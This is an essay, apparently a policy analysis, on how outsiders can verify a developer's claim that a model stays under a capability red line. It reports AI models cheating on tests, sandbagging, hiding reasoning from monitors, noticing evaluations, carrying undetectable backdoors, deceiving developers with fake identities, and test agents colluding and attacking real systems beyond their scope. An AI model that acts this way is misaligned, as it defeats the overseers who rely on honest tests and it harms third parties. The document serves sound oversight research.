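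A difference in a model's internal activity between tests and real use does not mean that its behaviour also differs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, separates recognising a test from behaving differently in it, and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which was measured. The most capable models give more cause for concern. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic shows that these models can already tell tests from real use very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that this increasingly undermines tests based on outputs alone.

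Test awareness also makes the positive control unreliable. A's staff may measure a detection probability of 0.9 using a reference model that never notices it is being tested. If the new model notices half the time and then hides its ability, the true detection probability is 0.45. A clean result would then leave a 12% chance that the new model has crossed the red line, but A's staff would calculate 2.4%, even if they were honest.

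Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes staged situations that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real deployment. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only those models and scenarios, and a later model may be better at telling the difference.

### Hidden triggers

A developer can also plant a backdoor that testers have no practical way to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can make the model approve an application by changing a few insignificant digits.

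One way to plant a backdoor in a classifier uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a hidden valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so a bank could test its model for years and see nothing wrong.

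This proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, that the tester has limited computing power and that the tester can only send inputs and look at outputs. A second group of constructions hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. But that result covers only two fairly simple kinds of model and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The paper leaves open whether this is possible for other popular training methods, and it does not prove that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who inspects the weights of a modern language model.

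The first result is a problem for B because the easiest check to ask for, putting its own questions to the model, would almost never detect a backdoor of this kind. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a trigger if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A little further training is less dependable, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. All of this assumes a developer who sets out to deceive, so it affects how far B can trust A but has almost no bearing on whether A can trust its own test.

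### How testers count cheating

Two people can watch the same test and report different results. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon at 50% success on software tasks, but the model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

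METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
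|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours |

If A and B had agreed on a limit of 40 hours, the model would have complied under METR's usual rule and broken the agreement under the other two. More than one of these rules can be reasonably defended. A model that looks up the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But scoring the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have managed the task honestly had it tried, and finding the hidden answer can itself take considerable skill.

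*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from AISI, reports that every model checked in AISI's cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, so the problem is not limited to Sol. The Decoder, a news site, lists rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. The models did not reliably admit cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI uses an automated monitor and people who read the transcripts to detect cheating, and it treats its counts as minimums. If B saw only a final score, B would not know how many attempts someone had reclassified or why.

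### Tests that nobody hears about

In the Bayes calculation, A ran one test and published whatever it found, but developers run many tests. Suppose A's model has crossed the line and A runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting this. The chance that all five detect it is 0.8^5, or 33%. At least one test therefore has a 67% chance of coming out clean, and A can publish that one and keep quiet about the rest.

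A single test with a detection probability of 0.8, published regardless of the result, would lower B's estimate from 20% to 4.8%. If B knows that A would publish any clean result it could get, the same report lowers the estimate only to 14.4%. Five clean results out of five would lower it to less than 0.01%, but this assumes the tests are independent. If they share a flaw, for example because the model recognises all of them, they may all miss the same violation, and five clean results are then no stronger evidence than one.

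A can get the same benefit without hiding a failed test by trying several versions of a model, several sets of instructions or several grading rules, and reporting the combination that looks best. Kaur recommends that developers register the harms they will test for, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision in advance. This would let outsiders notice when a planned test is missing from the results, but it would not reveal tests that A ran privately before registering.

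An outside tester does not remove the problem if the developer controls publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Readers cannot know whether a less favourable report would have come out.

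### When a model fails by a wide margin

Defenders of testing can fairly reply to much of this that if a model falls far enough short of the red line, testers can make large mistakes and still be right. For example, a model that cannot explain what a virus is will not help to build a biological weapon. METR argued this way about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond those it had already examined.

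That model would reach a hypothetical 40-hour limit only if the testers had underestimated its time horizon by a factor of about fifteen. AISI's larger token budget raised the cyber horizon sevenfold. The two measurements use different tasks and require different success rates, but comparing them gives some idea of how large a margin has to be. By METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is below the same limit by a factor of 3.5, and the top of its 95% interval is exactly 40 hours.

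The mathematics of Bova and colleagues supports the reply if the tests miss independently of one another. A model that has reached the line can look six units below it only if every test in between misses, which happens just 5% of the time at the earlier sensitivity of 0.5 per unit. But sandbagging gives the misses a common cause, and a model that deliberately fails the hard questions can fail the easy ones too. A wide margin therefore protects well against careless testers but poorly against a deceitful developer or model, unless there is independent reason to think the model is too limited for the deception.

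Companies' safety policies rely on a "safety buffer", the expectation that harmless early forms of an ability will appear some time before the dangerous form. Barnett and Thiergart see little support for this. Both forms could appear together if a third factor produces them, and a better method of elicitation could improve both at once. Their criticism applies most strongly to predictions about the next model. A low score obtained with strong elicitation is still some evidence that an existing model lacks the dangerous ability.

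Much of the margin has disappeared in the fields that red lines most often cover. In 2024, AISI for the first time tested a model that beat people with doctorates on its private set of biology questions, and leading models have since moved far ahead of them. Answering these questions, which cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory technique, is not the same as building a weapon, but A can no longer argue that its model knows too little biology to be of use. In cyber security, OpenAI itself has declared that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's highest threshold. It is less clear whether the margin has shrunk as much for the automation of AI research. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate this work, but it set aside its own time-horizon figures and relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

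The reply still holds for small and older models, and B could accept a clean result for one of those without learning much about the test. But users of A's newest model gained 8 points where the limit is 15, so the model would be over the limit if A's testers missed about half of the help it can give.

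## What outsiders need to see, and why each item is sensitive

To judge whether a better test would have found more than 8 points of help, B would have to know how A ran its trial and how the model behaves under conditions A did not try.

When Casper and colleagues wrote about audits in January 2024, outside auditors of leading models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. They argue for two further kinds of access. White-box access opens up the model's inner workings and lets auditors train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, break access down into smaller items and describe what evaluators gain from each and what the developer risks. B's requests might look like this:

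| Item | Doubt it answers | Who loses what if it leaks | Would a summary do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activations | Does the model hide an ability or a trigger? | A loses its product, and everyone loses the protection of A's safeguards | Hardly |
| Right to train the model further | Could a little training bring the ability out? | Attackers learn how to remove refusals | Partly: scores before and after, with the effort spent |
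| Versions without safeguards | Does the model lack the ability or only refuse? | The public faces criminals with a willing assistant | Partly: scores, if B trusts whoever ran the test |
| Raw reasoning traces | Did the model notice the test or hold back? | A loses ideas that competitors can copy | Poorly: a summary may omit the telling remark |
| Training data and methods | Did A teach the ability, or teach the model to fail the test? | A loses costly know-how | Often: topics, proportions and filters |
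| Test questions and grading rules | Did the test cover the dangerous stages? | The public is less safe, and testers lose the test | Partly: topics, counts and harmless samples |
| Transcripts and logs of all runs | Did A drop or miscount bad runs? | The public is exposed to dangerous answers, and staff lose privacy | Partly: totals, which B cannot check |
| Details of safeguards | Will the filters stop a determined user? | A's users lose protection, because attackers know what to get around | Often: error rates |
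| Staff testimony | Did anyone see a result that A left out? | Staff may lose their jobs, and A its reputation | No |

A summary helps most if B thinks A is honest but perhaps careless. If B suspects A of lying, a summary that A wrote is no better than A's announcement.

### Access to the model

With the weights, B could look for evidence that an ability is absent, which the model's answers alone cannot provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier can identify a user as liberal or conservative from the model's internal activity, the model probably cannot adapt to the difference. B might similarly check whether a model distinguishes a workable laboratory plan from a faulty one. But Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and describe thorough analysis of large systems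 as an open challenge.

A thief who copied the weights could train away the refusals, and smaller disclosures can also reveal a lot. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider can use log-probabilities, which show how likely a model rated each possible next token, to work out the model's size and parts of its design. According to Casper and colleagues, sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk, but some combinations of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the model. A therefore needs technical advice to know which of its secrets a request would expose.

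Permission to train the model would let B test whether it still lacks dangerous knowledge after further training. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data may not be enough either. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well as a safeguard for openly available protein models but would not necessarily survive further training. If A told B that its model's training data contained no virology, B would still want to know how quickly further training could add that knowledge.

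Versions without safeguards matter because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of the practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down. OpenAI's warning level is 80%, which is what the experts' most common answers scored. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which works out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, excludes refused questions from its scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. So the same answers put the model above or below the warning level, depending on how one treats refusals. Finding out how many of the 16 answers Astra knew would require a version that does not refuse.

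AISI's test of Astra before its release also depended on removing a safeguard, OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block attacks. AISI gave the model difficult cyber security challenges in which somebody appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

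OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so someone testing the public version might have seen little of it. But the published rates all come from runs without the classifiers, so they cannot show how much difference the classifiers make. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that it was in a simulation.

The instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published earlier the same month, gives 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Someone who knows only the 12% and 29.2% figures cannot tell whether AISI changed the scenarios, the way it counted attacks or something else. Both figures may be accurate, but B would have to read the instructions and the definition of an attack before relying on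 either.

### Reasoning traces and logs

Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task that tempted it to falsify data. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo could also read Astra's reasoning, where Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Without the reasoning traces, Apollo would have seen the same low rate and had less reason to doubt it.

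A might offer summaries of the reasoning instead. During AISI's tests, however, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long cyber tasks.

Raw traces may also be losing their value, so A could hand over every trace and still leave B unsure. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. In that experiment, Astra hid its sandbagging only when OpenAI told it to. In another, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. Merely mentioning that a monitor was reading its reasoning made Astra write down much less of it. The monitor then missed some attacks of a kind it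 had always caught before, although a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

Logs reveal faults in the test itself. In one OpenAI test, a model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, but was not supposed to know that there was only one. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some earlier versions of the model had worked this out from a software label containing the words "single_true", a shortcut that a score would not have revealed.

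The system card also says what access three outside evaluators had and what held them back:

| Evaluator | What it had | What limited its findings |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Pre-release versions, including one that does not refuse, with the safety filters off | It ran its virology questions on a version that could still refuse |
| Apollo Research | Three days with a near-final version, two of them with visible reasoning | Little time, and no access to Sol's reasoning for comparison |
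| AISI | Astra's raw reasoning, and runs without the cyber classifiers | Little time, missing summaries, and unfinished tests of how well monitors catch the model when it acts as an agent |

For comparison, Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

None of these cases involved the same people testing the same model both with and without access. They are better evidence that access changes what evaluators can conclude than that it changes what they measure. That is still a good reason for B to ask for access, because B needs to draw a conclusion.

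### Training, safeguards and staff

B could learn a good deal about A's training data without seeing it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, a developer lists the topics it excluded. At the middle, it also estimates how much material with dangerous uses got past its filters. Only the fullest level includes the detailed composition of the data and the methods for selecting it, which competitors would most like to copy. The middle level would answer most of B's questions if A is honest. But if A has trained its model to fail the biology test, A will leave that out of what it discloses.

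Knowing how a system works can help testers find flaws in its safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture. The team later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the released product. It at first thought they were useless to attackers, but after further analysis it combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. It is hard to say how much the early access contributed, since the flaws were in a product anyone could use.

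If A and B apply their limit to the model without its filters, B does not need to know how the filters work, but it may need to know about A's security. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can have an advantage over attackers, such as permission to retrain the model, but only as long as nobody steals the weights. If A argues that terrorists could never retrain its model, its argument depends on preventing theft, so B would have a legitimate reason to ask how A guards its weights. A would be especially reluctant to share that information with a rival state.

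Staff can testify about tests that are missing from the logs A is willing to show. An engineer who remembers a bad result can refute A's claim, but hearing from several who don't remember any adds little, since A may have chosen them or they may fear for their jobs. Questioning staff would also give B a chance to recruit them. B could instead ask for a channel for A's staff to report a breach without punishment, which would reveal nothing about the model unless someone had a breach to report.

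### Four reasons for secrecy

An AI company may refuse outsiders' requests for information to protect trade secrets, keep the model secure, avoid spreading hazardous knowledge, or meet privacy or contract requirements. Companies often give several of these reasons at once, but whether telling outsiders would do harm depends on the reason.

A's trade secrets would hurt A most if B learned them. If A's training method saves it a year of work, A could lose its lead by telling B about it, though telling a journalist might do little damage. The harm shrinks as others discover the same method, so A might agree to release some material after a delay.

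Information that affects security is dangerous in the hands of anyone who might attack A's systems, including B. It is also dangerous if B means well but stores it carelessly. A developer can change a filter or a password after a leak, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights.

Hazardous knowledge is different because B has as much to fear as A does from its spread to terrorists. If B is working with a government that employs virologists, the virologists may learn nothing new from A's test questions. A therefore has a weaker case for refusing to show the questions to anyone at B than for refusing to publish them.

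Some evidence is sensitive because privacy or contracts protect third parties. OpenAI's newer biology tests use unpublished laboratory results from a company and from academic researchers, which OpenAI may not be free to share. Logs can also contain personal details that nobody meant to record. When AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Consent or redaction can often solve this kind of problem.

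A single transcript may raise all of these concerns. It could contain a dangerous laboratory procedure, a way around A's filter, the design of A's tools and the name of the biologist who graded it. A can remove the name without weakening the evidence, but if it also removes the procedure, B's experts cannot judge how much the model helped.

### Why a weapons test is dangerous

Testing whether a model can help build a weapon means asking it for that help, and a successful answer is itself hazardous. One of SecureBio's tests is about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI reports that a version of Astra that does not refuse requests gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient and reliable in practice. The transcript would be the best evidence of what Astra achieved, but publishing it could help the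 people the screening is meant to stop.

If A's model really failed, its transcripts should contain mostly bad advice and be safer to show than those of a dangerous model. Withholding all of them as hazardous would suggest that some of the advice was good. But the grading notes would explain what was wrong with each answer, and a reader could use them to correct it. A might show the answers without the notes and let B's biologists do their own grading, but the questions themselves would still be hazardous.

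Some test details are dangerous to publish only for a limited time. OpenAI found that Astra had discovered two previously unknown flaws in widely used software during a cyber test and used them in its attacks. Until the software's maintainers fix the flaws, the logs contain working attacks. After that, OpenAI could release the logs with much less risk. The human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed in a similar way, so secrecy about biology has to last longer.

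A test can also do harm directly. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its cyber tests began to act against real people and organisations. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts 19 such cases in 122 attempts. In the worst, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to help with its attack. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

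Testers can reduce the danger by using harmless substitutes. Two of the biology tests in OpenAI's system card involve viruses that infect only bacteria and modified viruses that cannot reproduce. A model's skill with these is some evidence of its skill with dangerous organisms, but OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks are less directly relevant to real threats. B would have to decide how much a harmless task reveals about a harmful one, and settling that would require experiments that nobody should do.

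### Questions that stop working once published

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a published test may end up in the training data. This contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by exploiting a different one it recalled from the following year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol, so contamination did not account for all of its skill.

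Publishing the questions makes it easy for A to train its model to fail them. For a red line, this is a greater danger than accidental contamination, because accidental contamination would tend to produce false alarms.

Publishing the questions and answers would also distort the comparison with a search engine that A and B's limit depends on, because people in the search group could then find them online. If the search group's score rose from 30 to 36 and the model group's from 38 to 40, the measured gain would fall from 8 points to 4, and the model would look half as dangerous even though it hadn't changed.

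B could write its own questions and keep them secret until the day of the test. That would stop A from training on them beforehand, but if the model runs on A's computers, A can record the questions as they arrive. B would then need a new set each time, and experts take months to write good virology questions. It would take less work to retire part of the test every year and let outsiders inspect the old questions, once biologists have removed the most dangerous ones. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the retired questions, but they would have to assume that the ones still in use are about as good.

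### What it would take to get from 0.3 to 0.9

Suppose B thinks A's biology test had a 0.3 chance of detecting a crossing. A clean result then lowers B's suspicion only from 20% to 14.9%. If B thought the chance was 0.9, the same result would lower it to 2.4%. The table shows what B must learn by splitting the detection probability into the conditions that must all hold for the test to catch a crossing. The numbers are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

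| Condition | B's estimate | What would raise it to 0.98 | A's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover the stages where the model would help | 0.80 | B's biologists read a random sample of questions | Gives topics, refuses the questions |
| A tested the right model, without refusals | 0.75 | B confirms the version and tries it out | Refuses to hand it over |
| The testers drew out its full ability | 0.70 | B sees budgets, tools and results after further training | Gives budgets, refuses the right to train |
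| Graders noticed success, and A reported every run | 0.80 | B regrades a sample taken from complete logs | Gives totals, refuses transcripts |
| Neither the model nor A hid the ability | 0.90 | B examines activations, reasoning and training methods | Refuses |

The five estimates multiply to 0.30. For the product to reach 0.9, each would have to rise to about 0.98 (0.98^5 is 0.90). B cannot make up for a missing item by learning more about the others. If A satisfied B on everything except the version of the model, the detection probability would be 0.98^4 × 0.75, or 0.69, and a clean result would leave a 7% chance of a crossing.

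Suppose A publishes a respectable report, but includes only what it would share without much argument. This might raise B's estimates to 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, whose product is 0.44. B's estimated chance of a crossing would then fall only slightly, from 14.9% to 12.3%.

However, B may not need 0.9. A detection probability of 0.69 could deter A if the penalty for a crossing is severe, even though it leaves B with some doubt. This works only if A cannot learn in advance which crossings the test would miss.

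A positive control here is a model known to give more than 15 points of help. It could replace several of these items, because B could check whether the test catches it instead of estimating the quality of the questions, elicitation and grading separately. But such a model is over the red line, so A would break the agreement by building it unless the agreement made an exception. B would also need to know that the control is as hard to catch as a model A wanted to hide, which raises most of the same doubts again.

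### How much A could disclose at little cost

Premise 4, that the details outsiders need are sensitive, is true of the weights, versions that do not refuse, and successful answers about weapons. It is much less convincing for the number of questions, the score that counts as a warning, the computing budget, the length of the test, the number of runs, or the rule for counting refusals. OpenAI's system card includes many of these for its biology tests, along with experts' scores and the results before and after adjusting for refusals. Its change log also records that a misconfiguration had produced wrong figures for a set of health questions. Publishing that error was presumably embarrassing, but it did not help competitors or terrorists.

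AISI disclosed even more about a cyber test in December 2026. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI added that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security staff were defending the network, that one of Windows' protections was switched off, and that a wrongly configured router had given the models a better starting position than it intended. Readers need these details to interpret the result, and AISI could share them without revealing how OpenAI built its models.

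Published standards call for much the same information. Many of the criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, concern how the testers worked. Charnock and colleagues mention another standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Their own middle level of disclosure includes the method, sample size and confidence intervals. For sensitive internal results, they describe a less demanding option in which the developer only confirms or denies a statement. OpenAI did this for METR when it attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement reveals almost nothing about the model, but it commits the company to a claim that might later prove false.

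Differences between companies also suggest that some secrecy is optional. Stelling and colleagues found that the median developer scored 18% on their assessment of published safety frameworks, while a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%. The gap is largest for governance, which includes who is responsible for risk. A company can name that person without exposing its technology. A low score may mean that a company has no such arrangement or that it is hiding one, and B would want to know which.

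Companies also have reasons to call something sensitive when it is merely inconvenient. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues describe as unsubstantiated. They add that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to take its know-how to a competitor, since AI developers regularly hire from one another. A company that accepts that risk from hundreds of engineers has a weaker case for refusing a few auditors who are bound to secrecy. But this argument does little to support giving B access, because A can sue a former employee more easily than a foreign rival.

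Safe harbours for researchers would require even less of A. Under these proposals, a developer promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they probe its models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Outsiders could then choose their own questions, and A would not have to release anything new. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that such queries test the system people use, so a safe harbour would help outsiders check a limit on the public system. It would not give researchers a version without refusals, so a limit on the underlying model would remain largely untested. Some companies might also hesitate because they could not tell whether a person asking for weapons instructions was acting in good faith.

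A developer that has crossed the line can still complete a reporting form with false figures. But this is riskier than publishing a single sentence, because a leaked log or a former employee could later contradict any of the figures. If A reports 400 questions, 12 runs and a budget of 50 million tokens per task, and an engineer remembers 30 runs, B has a specific discrepancy to ask about.

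## Relying on an evaluator who is allowed to see

A will not give B its weights, test questions or transcripts. But it might show them to an evaluator both sides accept, who could tell B only whether the model has crossed the line. Brundage and colleagues favour this arrangement for the leading AI companies in general.

Only a few people, bound by contract to secrecy, then see the sensitive material. B still has to trust that the evaluator is skilled enough to find a crossing, has no reason to overlook one and is free to report it.

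The effect of that freedom depends on what A can do to an unwelcome report. In the earlier case, with a 20% chance of a crossing and a detection probability of 0.9, 200 of every 1,000 models have crossed the line and the test catches 180 of them. If A can rewrite bad reports as clean ones and does so for half of those 180, B reads 910 clean reports, of which 110 are wrong, so a clean report leaves a 12% chance of a crossing. If A can only block publication and blocks half, 90 reports never appear, but the 820 clean reports are unaffected and the chance stays at 2.4%.

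A right to block the report therefore harms B much less than a right to edit it, provided that B knew an evaluation was under way and notices when no report arrives. A missing report gives B a reason to ask questions, though it doesn't prove that the red line was crossed, since an honest company may also block a report to protect a real secret.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives both the findings and the terms METR had to accept for access.

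OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a program through a specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently mostly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

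Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their account of the incident on a sample that the company chose.

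To test whether the larger set was complete, they also drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although because of gaps in the transcripts, they could read only a bit over 90% of it. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but to hide an agent it would have had to remove that agent from both. An evaluator could do something similar for B by comparing the test runs A reports with A's records of computing use.

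About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators could not question this model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to know what to ask for. The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded four things B would want to know: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident was part of a pattern.

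Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also running about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it read. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators spot-checked Sol's work and caught other errors, but they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They said they could not have finished in time without AI help. An evaluator in this position depends partly on the honesty of a model made by the company it is examining.

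OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text. If OpenAI had insisted on a damaging cut, the investigators could have changed that statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. OpenAI's power over the text was therefore closer to a right to block than a right to edit.

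METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. Its interest in keeping companies' goodwill may matter more than the money. In a footnote, METR says that it relies on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in after future incidents. It says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Few evaluators admit as much, and the admission is a reason to trust METR's honesty, but also a reason for B to discount a favourable verdict slightly, since an unpaid evaluator may still hope to be invited back.

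The report is easy to believe because most of it embarrasses OpenAI, which had already disclosed the attack. B would be asking an evaluator to find that nothing happened, which is harder. The investigators are much more careful when they report not finding something. They saw no agent succeed in deleting its own records, but agents later gained further control of OpenAI's systems, and the investigators could not rule out that some had succeeded by then. They also estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had faked. The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an evaluator who reads A's logs for B now has to consider whether the model, and not only A, has altered them.

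### Evaluators who stay

An evaluator who visits for a few days sees only what the company has gathered for them. Ordinary tests before a release can be even more limited. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and that researchers often share a single connection to the model, which limits how much they can run.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's".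 They could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. This could help B where better access to one finished model does not, because someone who works in A's offices for a year has a fair chance of hearing about a biology test that A ran and never mentioned.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as spending on capacity for embedded evaluation, and Accenture describes it more broadly as spending on building AI safely. The money is not a fee for evaluating Anthropic. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly for now, but would like state or pooled funds to pay for such work in the long run. Anthropic is also discussing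 pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the consultancy's staff on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier. If Faculty found that Claude was dangerous, it would be criticising a product that its parent company helps customers to adopt. But Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and could afford to lose the evaluation contract, whereas a small evaluator might not survive losing its main client. Accenture also has a reason to be careful because its reputation matters to thousands of other clients. B cannot tell from outside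 which of these incentives would have more influence.

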